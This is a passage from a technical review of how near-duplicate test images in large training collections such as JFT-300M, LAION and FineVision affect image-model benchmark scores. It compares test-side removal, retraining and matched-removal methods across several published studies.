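Sun and colleagues did the same for object detection, where a model draws a box around each object and names it. Of the 8,000 MS-COCO pictures they tested on, 1,648 (about a fifth) had near-duplicates in JFT-300M. Detection scores aren't simple averages over pictures, so the identity doesn't apply exactly. Removing the duplicates lowered the JFT-300M model's score from 36.8 to 36.7 on the main measure and from 57.1 to 56.8 on a more lenient one. The ImageNet-only model's score rose from 34.5 to 34.6 on the first and stayed at 54.0 on the second. These changes are consistent with the copies helping a little, but they are small compared with the JFT-300M model's lead of 2 to 3 points.

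Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, trained models to predict the hashtags of up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. For each test picture with a close enough match, they inspected the 21 nearest Instagram photographs by hand. They confirmed duplicates for 150 of ImageNet's validation pictures (0.30%), and for 0.17% of the test pictures in Caltech-UCSD Birds, 0.41% in Places-365 (a benchmark of scenes) and 0.12% in MS-COCO.

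Mahajan and colleagues counted every duplicate as a wrong answer instead of dropping it. This lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 83.9% on ImageNet, from 89.2% to 89.0% on the birds and from 58.0% to 57.6% on Places-365. Because this sets A_unseen to zero, it gives a true lower limit on accuracy for the duplicates they found, however easy or hard those pictures are. The limit is useful only when overlap is rare. Counting all of Sun and colleagues' 5,536 flagged pictures as wrong would lower their model's score from 79.2% to about 70.5%, which is too loose a limit to tell us much about its real accuracy.

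Mahajan and colleagues point out that models pretrained on ImageNet also need to be checked for test-set duplicates. An estimated 5% of the Caltech-UCSD Birds test pictures are also in ImageNet's training set, about 30 times the rate they found in the Instagram data. A researcher who checks only new web-scale collections could therefore miss a larger overlap in the training data of the older model used for comparison. Mahajan and colleagues also give ImageNet's overlap with JFT-300M as 1.78%, but this appears to be Sun and colleagues' figure for ImageNet's own training set.

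### The ImageNet score that rose by a full point

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019), whose duplicate counts appeared earlier, reports the largest set of these results. The Google team pretrained models on three collections, fine-tuned them on five benchmarks and scored each with and without the flagged pictures. Of the 15 scores, eight fell after removal, four stayed the same and three rose. The table shows seven of the 15, and its last column is calculated from the published scores and counts.

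| Test set | Pretraining data | Overlap rate | Full score | Clean score | Implied accuracy on flagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | JFT-300M | 4.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-21k | 8.9% | 91.2% | 90.7% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 1.4% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 93% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | JFT-300M | 16.4% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | JFT-300M | 12.9% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 87% |
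| ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | 7.7% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 75% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 1.8% | 80.3% | 81.3% | 24% |

On CIFAR-100 and the pets benchmark, the models did better on the flagged pictures, as one would expect if copies help. The largest fall in accuracy after removing those pictures was 0.5 points, for CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-21k. Allowing for rounding, this implies that accuracy was 4 to 7 points higher on the 890 flagged pictures than on the rest, a gap too large to be chance. Kolesnikov and colleagues don't report how models trained without the copies did on the same pictures, so the flagged pictures could still just be easier.

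Kolesnikov and colleagues' conclusion that near-duplicates barely affect their results fits most of the table but not the last row, where removing 879 pictures raised ImageNet accuracy by one percentage point. For so few pictures to lower the average that much, the model must have classified only about 24% of them correctly (19% to 30%, allowing for rounding), even though its training data contained near-copies of them.

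Kolesnikov and colleagues don't explain the rise. One possible explanation is that the copies carry different labels from the test pictures. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, but one photograph can fit two classes, and a few classes are almost synonyms, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If the makers of ImageNet removed repeated pictures within each class but not between classes, most of the surviving copies would have conflicting labels. A model that had memorised a training copy labelled "sunglass" would then get the same picture wrong in the test set if it was labelled "sunglasses" there, so the overlap would have lowered the score.

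The result for ImageNet-21k is consistent with this. Since ImageNet-21k includes ImageNet's training set, most of the 879 pictures should be among the 3,834 flagged there. If the model pretrained on ImageNet-21k also got 24% of those 879 right, it must have got about 90% of the other 2,955 right, compared with 85.3% of the clean pictures. A small group of mislabelled or ambiguous pictures could then account for the whole rise of 0.8 points and hide a benefit from the other copies.

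The explanation is still a conjecture. Neither Kolesnikov and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues, who found a similar number of duplicates, reports whether the labels of the matched pictures agree. Comparing the labels of the 879 pairs would settle most of the question and take very little work. The pictures could also be confusing for another reason, such as showing several objects, but that would not easily explain why a model does so badly on pictures it had trained on with the right label.

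### A re-test on image retrieval

In 2026, Woo and colleagues removed the 15 images they had confirmed as duplicates, along with their captions, from three benchmarks. They then re-scored their long-caption model, CAFT, and two earlier models, LongCLIP and DeBias-CLIP. They measured recall@1, the share of queries for which the correct match ranks first, and averaged it over the three benchmarks and over image-to-text and text-to-image search.

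| Model | All pictures | Without the 15 copies |
|---|---|---|
| CAFT | 86.89% | 86.91% |
| LongCLIP | 70.48% | 70.49% |
| DeBias-CLIP | 84.15% | 84.15% |

No average moved by more than 0.02 points. The largest single change was on DCI, a benchmark of 7,805 pictures, where CAFT's accuracy at finding the picture for a caption rose from 72.42% to 72.50%. Removing seven failed searches would raise that score only to 72.48%. The rest of the rise must come from the remaining searches becoming slightly easier. Unlike in classification, each picture in a retrieval benchmark is also a wrong answer to every other caption, so removing it leaves fewer wrong answers.

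Removing the two copied pictures from Urban-1k, a benchmark of 1,000 city scenes, changed CAFT's accuracy at finding the caption for a picture from 93.60% to 93.59%. These scores correspond to 936 correct answers out of 1,000 and 934 out of 998, so CAFT had matched both pictures correctly. DeBias-CLIP's score changed from 92.70% to 92.69%, which means it had also matched both, although it learned from a different collection of pictures. So CAFT may well have got them right without the copies in its training data.

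## Removing duplicates from the training data and retraining

Test-side removal can't show whether CAFT matched the two copied city scenes because it had trained on them or because they were easy. To find out, a researcher can delete the copies from the training data, train a second model in the same way and score both models on the same pictures. The second model's accuracy on the flagged pictures is A_unseen, which test-side removal can't measure. A picture that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other, so differences in difficulty largely cancel when the two models' scores are compared.

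But the second model has also trained on less data, which can weaken it for reasons unrelated to copies. The clean pictures show by how much. Suppose 1,000 of a benchmark's 10,000 pictures have copies in the training data. The original model labels 85% of these and 75% of the others correctly, and scores 76% overall. The retrained model gets 81% and 74%, and scores 74.7%. The full score has fallen by 1.3 points, but accuracy on the clean pictures also fell by 1 point, although they had no copies to lose. If the flagged pictures would have lost that point anyway, the copies added 3 points on the flagged pictures and only 0.3 points to the full score. Writing A′ for the retrained model's accuracy,

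effect of the copies on the flagged pictures = (A_overlap − A′_overlap) − (A_clean − A′_clean)

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that losing data hurts both groups equally. Another safeguard is to train a third model after deleting the same number of pictures at random. If it loses as much accuracy as the second model, the copies weren't the cause. Random deletion is a weak control when the filter also removes pictures that only resemble the benchmark's, because those are often the most useful for learning its classes. A better control deletes pictures that resemble the removed ones but aren't copies of benchmark pictures.

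Retraining takes a lot of computing time. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained at least 16 small CLIP models for their main comparisons, and each took several days on eight A100 graphics processors. One mid-sized BiT model had to train on JFT-300M for eight GPU-months before its progress became clear.

Training once and then making the model unlearn the duplicates would take less computation than retraining. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) compares unlearning a subset of the data, such as birds, with leaving it out of training, using CLIP models trained from scratch on ImageNet. The two methods gave similar average results when the models then learned from a few labelled examples. The experiment removed whole groups of classes, so it doesn't show that unlearning can remove the effect of a few hundred copies scattered among 400 million images.

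### BiT-L without its near-duplicates

Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google trained two versions of BiT-L, their largest BiT model, one on all of JFT-300M and one on JFT-300M without near-duplicates of any test image. They then fine-tuned both versions on each benchmark. The ± figures show how much the score varied across three fine-tuning runs.

| Test set | All of JFT-300M | Near-duplicates removed |
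|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 87.8% | 87.54% ± 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 99.37% ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.6% | 93.51% ± 0.08 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 96.8% | 96.62% ± 0.23 |
| Oxford Flowers | 99.7% | 99.63% ± 0.03 |

Kolesnikov and colleagues removed fewer than 50,000 duplicates from 300 million training images, retrained, and saw no drastic difference. A control that removed the same number of images at random would add little, because losing so few should have no measurable effect.

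Removing the 6,470 flagged pictures from the ImageNet test set raised the score by 0.1 points, which suggested that their copies in the training data had not helped. But retraining without those copies lowered the score by about 0.26 points, or 130 fewer pictures classified correctly. If all 130 were among the flagged pictures, the copies had raised accuracy on those by about 2 points. Removing the flagged pictures from the test set would not have shown this gain if they were slightly harder than the rest.

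The fall could also be partly chance. The ± 0.02 covers variation from repeated fine-tuning of one pretrained network, but the two columns come from separate pretraining runs, which can differ by more. Cherti and colleagues' two identical runs of a smaller CLIP model differed by about 0.1 points. Kolesnikov and colleagues report only overall accuracy for the two versions of BiT-L, without separate results for the 6,470 flagged pictures and the other 43,530, so we can't tell where the fall occurred.

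### Pruning LAION to match ImageNet

Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted to explain why CLIP does much better on drawings than models trained on ImageNet. One possible reason is that LAION contains pictures very similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and ImageNet's training set does not. To test this, they removed the similar pictures from LAION and retrained CLIP.

They measured similarity with the vectors of a CLIP model. For test picture t_i and training set D, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

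s_i(D) = the largest cosine similarity between t_i and any picture in D

They call the collection of these values for a whole test set the similarity gap. They computed it for ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was closer to some test picture than the nearest ImageNet training picture was.

Suppose a test set contains a drawing of a lighthouse, and the closest picture in ImageNet's training set has a similarity of 0.62 to it. LAION has a resized copy of the drawing at 0.97, a different drawing of a lighthouse at 0.81, an engraving of a harbour at 0.70 and a photograph of a lighthouse at 0.60. Pruning keeps the photograph and deletes the other three pictures because their similarity is above 0.62, even though only the resized copy is a duplicate.

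They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M from which they had already removed near-duplicate images. They added ImageNet's training images, each captioned "a photo of a" followed by its class name, so that every training set would contain the nearest ImageNet image. They then trained a ViT-B/32, a small CLIP architecture, on the full collection and on pruned versions of it.

| Pruned to match ImageNet's similarity to | Images removed | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
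|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.9% | 43.99% |
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.62% | 49.58% | 72.74% | 45.08% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% | 44.12% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% | 45.08% |
| All six test sets | 12,352,759 | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% | 44.39% |

The other two test sets in the combined pruning were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. Pruning for either of them, or for ObjectNet, removed fewer than 280,000 pictures and barely changed the scores.

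Pruning hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet's validation pictures, but the model had also been trained on ImageNet's training pictures, so this was not a normal zero-shot test. Adding those pictures had raised accuracy from 62.12% to 68.66%. Some of them are near-duplicates of validation pictures, and pruning did not remove these. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on the validation pictures was 62.12% both before and after pruning, so the LAION pictures most similar to them gave the model no measurable advantage.

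Accuracy did fall on the drawings, by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch after pruning for that test set and by 3.4 points on ImageNet-R after pruning for that one. Pruning for the four other test sets changed the ImageNet-Sketch score by at most 0.6 points, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the larger falls.

### How much of the fall comes from copies

For ImageNet-Sketch, pruning removed about 164 training pictures per test drawing. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates for only about 3% of the test drawings, so most of the deleted pictures must have been other drawings rather than copies.

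From these scores, we can roughly estimate how much of the 5.4-point drop came from losing the copies. Before any pruning for test sets, a model trained on LAION labelled up to 69% of the duplicated drawings correctly. If losing the copies lowered this to 45%, about the average for the pruned model, the score on the full test set would fall by 0.03 × 24, or about 0.7 points. With pHash's overlap rate of 5.15% instead of 3%, it would fall by 1.2 points. Even if the pruned model got all of the 3% wrong, the copies would explain only about 2 of the 5.4 points. These estimates leave out any copies that both searches missed.

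The ImageNet-R results also suggest that other drawings mattered more than near-duplicates. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered the ImageNet-R score to 69.35%, slightly below the 69.48% after pruning for ImageNet-R itself. The two test sets share some drawings, but only about 1% of ImageNet-R's pictures were near-duplicates, too few to account for a loss of 3.5 points. Pruning had probably removed drawings from which the model learned how objects look when drawn.

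Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared random pruning with similarity-based pruning at 50, 100 and 150 million pictures, but did not train a control with 8.3 million or 5.7 million random pictures removed. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and the validation set fell much faster when they removed the most similar pictures first. Removing the 100 million pictures least similar to the six test sets left average accuracy unchanged, at 50.7%. Losing 4% of the collection at random would therefore probably lower accuracy only slightly, and the 5.4-point fall comes from which pictures they removed.

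Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked whether the removed pictures were simply better training data for any task. They scored the heavily pruned models on MNIST and SVHN, two sets of digit images that look nothing like ImageNet. In several cases, removing the pictures most similar to ImageNet's test sets raised accuracy on digits, so those pictures were useful for tests like ImageNet but not better for every task.

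### Accuracy rises with similarity

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also grouped the test drawings by their similarity to the nearest LAION picture. Accuracy was 35% on drawings with a similarity of 0.38 and rose with similarity to a maximum of 69% on drawings with a copy in LAION.

Some of the 34-point rise would remain even if the model had never seen the nearest neighbours, because conventional drawings of common objects are easier to recognise than unusual drawings and are also more likely to have close neighbours in LAION. The model still mislabels about a third of the drawings that have copies in its training data, even after 32 passes over that data.

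Cherti and colleagues' larger model did no better on the flagged drawings in ImageNet-Sketch than on the rest. The two results may differ because pHash mistakenly flags some uncopied drawings, while a very high CLIP similarity selects drawings that are easy for a CLIP model to represent. Neither comparison isolates the effect of having a copy in the training data.

### The 14% comparison

For models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on the validation set predicts accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fairly well. The CLIP model pruned for ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.34% on the validation set. An ImageNet-trained model with that score should get roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, but the pruned CLIP model got 44.78%.

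The closest training picture to each test drawing is about equally similar in both training sets, so very close matches can't explain the 30-point difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the scale and diversity of CLIP's training data matter more to its performance than high similarity between training and test pictures.

But matching only the single closest picture doesn't control for how many other pictures are nearly as close. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had about 8.9 million pictures just below the permitted similarity, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet's training set. If one drawing of a lighthouse at the limit helps a little, dozens could help a lot. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect these pictures to have a large influence. The result is strong evidence that copies don't explain CLIP's accuracy on drawings, but weaker evidence that training on drawings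 in general doesn't explain it.

### Removing every drawing

A year later, the same group tested the effect of drawings in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which sorted LAION-200M by visual style. They labelled 19,000 of its pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous cases, and used most of these to train classifiers. They made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted as photographs or renditions were classified correctly. This gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The remaining pictures could not be classified with enough certainty to use.

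Running the classifiers on the earlier study's most heavily pruned dataset showed that at least 6.4% of it, or more than 11 million images, was still renditions. The model trained on that dataset had therefore seen millions of such images before it was tested on drawings that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

They then trained the same small CLIP architecture on 57 million photographs and, as a control, on 57 million randomly chosen pictures from LAION-200M. For a third model, they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

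| Training data, 57 million pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.62% | 40.66% |
| Photographs with 13 million renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy fell by nearly 19 points on renditions and by less than 1 point on photographs. Some test sets mix the two styles, so the group also cleaned those sets with the classifiers, and the drop on renditions grew to about 22 points. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures.

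The control makes this result easier to interpret than the earlier pruning, because both training sets are the same size and copies can explain little of the 19-point difference. The random 57 million images are less than a third of LAION-200M, so they should include copies of well under 5% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, the test set with the highest overlap rate. Nearly all of the difference must therefore come from learning about renditions in general.

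The group calls this domain contamination. No test picture has leaked, so a check for copies will not find it. The scores are still a valid measure of how well CLIP labels drawings, and are misleading only as evidence that CLIP can recognise drawings after learning from photographs.

Accuracy depends on how often a concept appears in the training data as well as on the style of the pictures. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "hat", appeared in both the picture and the caption across several training collections. Accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in its frequency across the CLIP models they tested. The trend persisted when they controlled for the similarity of individual training and test pictures, so copies and near-copies don't explain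 it. They did not retrain any models, and common concepts may also be easier to recognise. But the trend fits the pruning results, since deleting 8 million drawings makes many drawn objects rarer.

### An experiment with matched removal

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used both difference-in-differences and matched removal in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, which studies programs that predict how highly people would rate a caption for a given picture. The training data for one program, Pearl, contains 68.4% of the samples in a test set called Polaris, with the same human ratings attached. These duplicates are unusually harmful because they include the answers, which leaked web pictures often do not.

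Retraining Pearl without the duplicates lowered its score on Polaris, which measures how well a model's ranking of captions agrees with people's, from 61.32 to 57.61 on a scale where 100 is close to perfect agreement. The score fell by about 6.4 points on the duplicated samples and by 1.2 on samples with unfamiliar pictures. The difference, 5.2 points, is the estimated effect of the duplicates, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 6.4.

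The 1.2-point fall is a general effect of losing data, as Pearl also lost 1.1 points on Composite, an older benchmark with almost no overlap. Removing the duplicates had cut Pearl's training set by 13.7%. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed an equal number of similar samples that appear in no test set, Pearl kept its full advantage on the duplicated samples, so the advantage came from the duplicates and not from the size of the training set.

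The advantage also grew with training. The models trained with duplicates led by 2.5 points on the duplicated samples after one pass through the data, and by 10.4 points by the last passes. On all other samples, the scores stayed within half a point of each other. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but a loss of useful data would not.

A second program, DENEB, gained only an estimated 0.3 points from its duplicates, with an interval that includes zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two programs to repetition, because Pearl's training set contains each duplicated caption an average of 6.4 times and DENEB's contains it once. The gain also depends on the program itself. When they trained simpler models on the same data, a small neural network gained several times as much from duplicates as a linear model in most comparisons.

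This may affect how far the LAION results apply to other models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from a collection with repeated pictures removed, so a leaked test picture would usually appear once per training pass. In the full LAION-400M, a popular picture can appear many times. Copies might therefore help a model trained on the full collection more than their experiment suggests, although CLIP learns from captions rather than human ratings.

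Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by adding test pictures to the training data. *Never Seen Before* (2026) concerns composed image retrieval, in which a model searches for a picture using another picture and a written change, such as "the same dog on a beach". Training CLIP on a benchmark's own pictures raised its score, and larger models gained more. Deliberate training exposes the model to the test pictures much more than a few copies among hundreds of millions of pictures would. It also teaches the model what the benchmark's pictures generally look like, so memorisation may not explain the whole gain.

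### Removing test images from FineVision

In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) ran another retraining experiment, this time on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They assembled a training collection of 17.3 million images, used the copy detector SSCD to compare them with the images in 66 public benchmarks, and flagged every training image with a similarity of at least 0.95 to a test image. They did the same for three older collections. They then trained models with 460 million parameters on each collection, with and without the flagged images, and averaged their scores on 11 benchmarks.

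In the table, the number of flagged images is calculated from the published sizes and percentages.

| Training collection | Flagged share | Flagged images | Average score | Fall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 3.05% | About 61,000 | 38.9 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.15% | About 54,000 | 35.9 | 2.7 |
| Cambrian-7M | 2.29% | About 124,000 | 44.6 | 3.7 |
| FineVision | 1.02% | About 176,000 | 49.6 | 1.6 |

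Like the Keye-VL counts, these percentages count training images instead of test pictures, so they can't be compared with the overlap rates for ImageNet.

Wiedmann and colleagues rescaled each benchmark's scores to run from 0 to 100 before averaging them, because accuracy on some benchmarks isn't reported as a percentage. A fall of 2.8 points is therefore not necessarily a fall of 2.8 percentage points in accuracy. They published the falls only as averages for each collection, so readers can't check whether the benchmarks with the most flagged images lost the most.

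Wiedmann and colleagues attribute the falls to test data contamination. FineVision's results are consistent with this, since it had the smallest flagged share and the smallest fall. But the pattern does not hold among the older collections, where The Cauldron had the largest flagged share and Cambrian-7M had the largest fall. The relationship is weak evidence for or against contamination as the cause, because there are only four collections and they also differ in size and content.

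Repetition could explain why FineVision lost less despite having the most flagged images. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those using a smaller collection should have trained on each image more often. If copies help more with each repetition, as they did for Pearl, the smaller collections would lose more when the copies are removed.

Another possibility is that removing the flagged images took away useful training examples. Wiedmann and colleagues' examples of false matches include charts made from one template with different numbers, which score just above the threshold. A chart with different numbers doesn't contain the answer to a test question, but training on it helps the model learn to read that kind of chart. Several source datasets, including ChartQA and AI2D, share a name with one of the 11 benchmarks, so the flagged images are probably much more similar to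 the tests than a random sample of the training data would be.

Wiedmann and colleagues describe no model trained with random or similar images removed. Removing 1% to 3% of the images at random would probably lower results by much less than 3 points, since the general effect of removing 13.7% of Pearl's samples was a drop of only about 1 point. Removing the images most similar to the tests can have a larger effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 4% of the training pictures and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, of which copies probably explain about 1. The split could be similar for FineVision, but copies could also have a much larger effect there, because its training data pairs images with questions and answers.

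Two controls would help separate these explanations. One is to remove the same number of unflagged images from the same source datasets, such as other charts from ChartQA. The other is to report the drops in accuracy separately for test questions with and without a flagged image, which requires no further training because it uses only the answers of existing models.

The experiment could also understate the effect of copies. Every model used the same vision encoder, SigLIP 2, which Google had already trained on web images. Removing images from FineVision doesn't undo the effect of any copies in the encoder's earlier training data. SSCD also missed some hand-drawn copies, which scored just below the threshold.

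### What dataset builders do with the flagged images

Wiedmann and colleagues released FineVision with the flagged images still in it because they did not consider a match definite proof of contamination. They also released their search software and the SSCD vectors for the 66 benchmarks, so anyone who trains on the collection can filter it first. This avoids discarding harmless charts, but a model's developer has to do the filtering, and readers need to know whether they did. In contrast, matches were removed from DataComp and COYO-700M before release.

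Other researchers filter only the data for a later stage of training. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) searched LAION-2B for pictures relevant to five benchmarks, such as photographs of particular aircraft, removed duplicates of their evaluation pictures, and fine-tuned CLIP on the rest. But their starting model had been trained on LAION-2B, so its training could already have included the same duplicates. Because every version starts from the same model, the filter keeps the comparison between fine-tuning datasets fair, but it doesn't rule out contamination in the final scores.

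## Why the caption or label beside a duplicate matters

A hash search can find a copy of a test picture in the training data, but it doesn't examine the text that came with the copy. A model like CLIP trains on that text instead of a label. A blog's copy of a lighthouse photograph might have the caption "Lighthouse at dusk" or "Day 3 of our holiday", and only the first connects the picture with the word "lighthouse".

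### What CLIP learns from one pair

During training, CLIP has to pick each picture's own caption out of the 32,768 in the batch. Let v be the picture's vector, t the vector of its caption, and t̄ the average of all the caption vectors in the batch, each weighted by the probability that CLIP gave it. Differentiating the loss for this picture shows which way a training step pushes v:

change in v = η · (t − t̄)

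Here η is a small positive number. The formula is a simplification, because CLIP also rescales its vectors to length one, and training adjusts the network's weights instead of moving v directly.

A zero-shot test compares v with a sentence for each class. If c_right and c_wrong are the vectors for the right class and a wrong one, the right class's lead changes by

change in lead = η · (t − t̄) · (c_right − c_wrong)

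Suppose the caption "Lighthouse at dusk" has a similarity of 0.80 to "A photo of a lighthouse." and 0.50 to "A photo of a teapot.", and the batch average is equally similar to both. The lighthouse sentence's lead then grows by 0.30η. The caption "Day 3 of our holiday" might have a similarity of 0.52 to both sentences, so the lead wouldn't change. If the caption came from a shop that used the photograph to advertise a teapot, the lead would shrink.

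Once CLIP picks the right caption with near certainty, t̄ is almost equal to t and CLIP learns very little more from the pair. A caption about a lighthouse is easy to pick from a batch with few other lighthouses, so CLIP can often match it to its photograph without learning anything specific to that photograph.

### Country211

Country211 tests whether a model can tell which country a photograph was taken in. Radford and colleagues built it from photographs with GPS coordinates in the Flickr collection YFCC100M, choosing 100 test pictures for each of 211 countries. The labels come from the coordinates, so a photograph can have a correct label even if its owner never wrote down where it was taken.

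CLIP's training data include the roughly 15 million YFCC100M photographs that have an English title or description, about a sixth of the collection. That largely explains why 21.5% of Country211's test pictures, or about 4,500, have a copy in the training data. CLIP's accuracy was only 0.2 points higher on the full test set than on the subset without those pictures. That is about 42 extra correct answers, or a gap of about 0.9 points between the copied pictures and the rest. The standard error of that gap is up to 0.8 points, so it could be chance. If having a copy in the training data raised accuracy on those pictures by much more than 3 points, this result would be unlikely, unless those pictures were also harder.

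Radford and colleagues read the training text for these duplicates and found that it often did not mention the location. They suggest this may explain the small gain, but they don't report how many captions named the country.

Another of their experiments, run for a different purpose, supports the explanation. They trained one small CLIP model on only the filtered YFCC100M photographs and another on an equally large sample of CLIP's full training data. If that sample was random, only about 4% of it came from YFCC100M, so the first model saw far more of Country211's test pictures. The table gives each model's zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a linear classifier, which uses only the image encoder and learns from the benchmark's own labelled examples.

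| Benchmark | Zero-shot, YFCC100M only | Zero-shot, sample of full data | Linear classifier, YFCC100M only | Linear classifier, sample of full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country211 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 23.1% | 17.3% |
| Birdsnap | 19.9% | 4.5% | 47.4% | 35.3% |
| Oxford Flowers | 48.6% | 21.7% | 94.4% | 89.8% |

On Country211, training on Flickr photographs improved the linear classifier by 5.8 points but left zero-shot accuracy unchanged. The image encoder apparently learned more about what different countries look like, but the captions did not connect those visual features to the countries' names.

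The zero-shot score also limits how much the model can have memorised. If 21.5% of the test pictures were in its training data, it labelled at most 24% of those pictures correctly after training on them 32 times, and it would have reached 24% only if all its correct answers were on them.

Captions often leave out the place in other collections too. *Where Do Images Come From?*, a 2026 caption analysis, found no specific location in 55.1% of the captions it studied from Re-LAION2B-en, a later release of LAION's English data, and in 57.6% of those from DataComp's main training set. In Re-LAION2B-en, 77.2% of the captions that specified a location referred to 15 countries. Country211 gives all 211 countries equal weight, so even the captions that name a place would mostly help with a small part of the test.

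Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, has CLIP's largest estimated gain from overlap and may be a contrasting case. People who photograph birds often name the species, which is what a model must identify in Birdsnap. This is a conjecture, because Radford and colleagues don't describe the captions of the Birdsnap duplicates, and the 0.6-point gain from overlap could be chance. Models do seem to learn the names of birds from Flickr captions, since zero-shot accuracy in the table rose by 15.4 points. Copies could account for at most 12.1 of those points, because 12.1% of Birdsnap's test pictures were flagged. Radford and colleagues suspect that YFCC100M has many photographs of birds.

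A hash search compares only images, but an overlap check could also examine their captions. For benchmarks of questions about images, *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) first looks for training images with a CLIP similarity above 0.9 to a test image. It then uses GPT-4 to judge whether the training caption gives away the answer. The highest overlap rate was 84.46% for images alone and 33.13% for images with a revealing caption. CLIP can give different pictures of the same thing a similarity above 0.9, so neither figure is a rate of true copies.

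### Copies with the right label

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR's training sets for copies of its test images. Every training image has a label from the same list of classes as the test, so a copy can come with the correct answer.

They trained a small neural network on each training set and used its vectors to find the nearest training picture for every test picture. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and sorted them into exact duplicates, near-duplicates from the same camera shot, very similar pictures, and different pictures. The search stopped after 20 pairs in a row were judged different. It also covered duplicates within the test set.

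For CIFAR-10, Barz and Denzler found 286 test pictures with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set. For CIFAR-100, the counts were 891 and 104. Their overall rates of 3.3% and 10% combine the two kinds, so the overlap with the training sets alone is 2.9% and 8.9%. Most of the pairs were near-duplicates. Recht and colleagues reported a rate of 8% for CIFAR-10, using their own definition.

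Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR came from. They compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data and rejected it if it duplicated any of them. They named the new test sets ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100, left the training sets unchanged, and tested six networks on the old and new test sets. The table gives the error rates and their rise in percentage points.

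| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | Rise | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 0.52 | 27.82% | 31.34% | 3.52 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 0.51 | 26.05% | 29.24% | 3.19 |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 0.36 | 18.95% | 21.48% | 2.53 |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 0.30 | 18.62% | 21.02% | 2.40 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 0.39 | 18.38% | 20.84% | 2.46 |
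| PyramidNet | 3.58% | 4.00% | 0.42 | 17.05% | 19.38% | 2.33 |

The error rate rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The 9% to 14% "drop in accuracy" described in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in the error rate. The ranking of the networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only WRN-28-10 and DenseNet-BC changed places, and they had been 0.01 points apart.

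ResNet-110 made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test pictures that had a copy in the training set, and it misclassified only 2.9% of those in CIFAR-100. Its error rate on the other CIFAR-100 test pictures was about 28%, calculated from the published figures. The gap in accuracy between copied and other pictures was therefore about 25 points on CIFAR-100, compared with about 1 point for CLIP on Country211.

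Losing the copies explains only part of the rise in error. Dropping the test pictures with copies in the training set would have raised ResNet-110's error by about 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.15 points on CIFAR-10. Replacing them raised it by 3.2 and 0.5 points, so the new pictures must have been harder than the ones that stayed. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 got at least 16% of the replacements wrong, compared with 5.4% of the pictures without training copies. The duplicated pictures may also have been easier than average. Barz and Denzler could have checked this by retraining without the copies.

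Another weakness of the comparison with Country211 is that the CIFAR networks learned from 50,000 images and CLIP from 400 million. The labels are therefore only one of several reasons the copies might have helped the CIFAR networks more.

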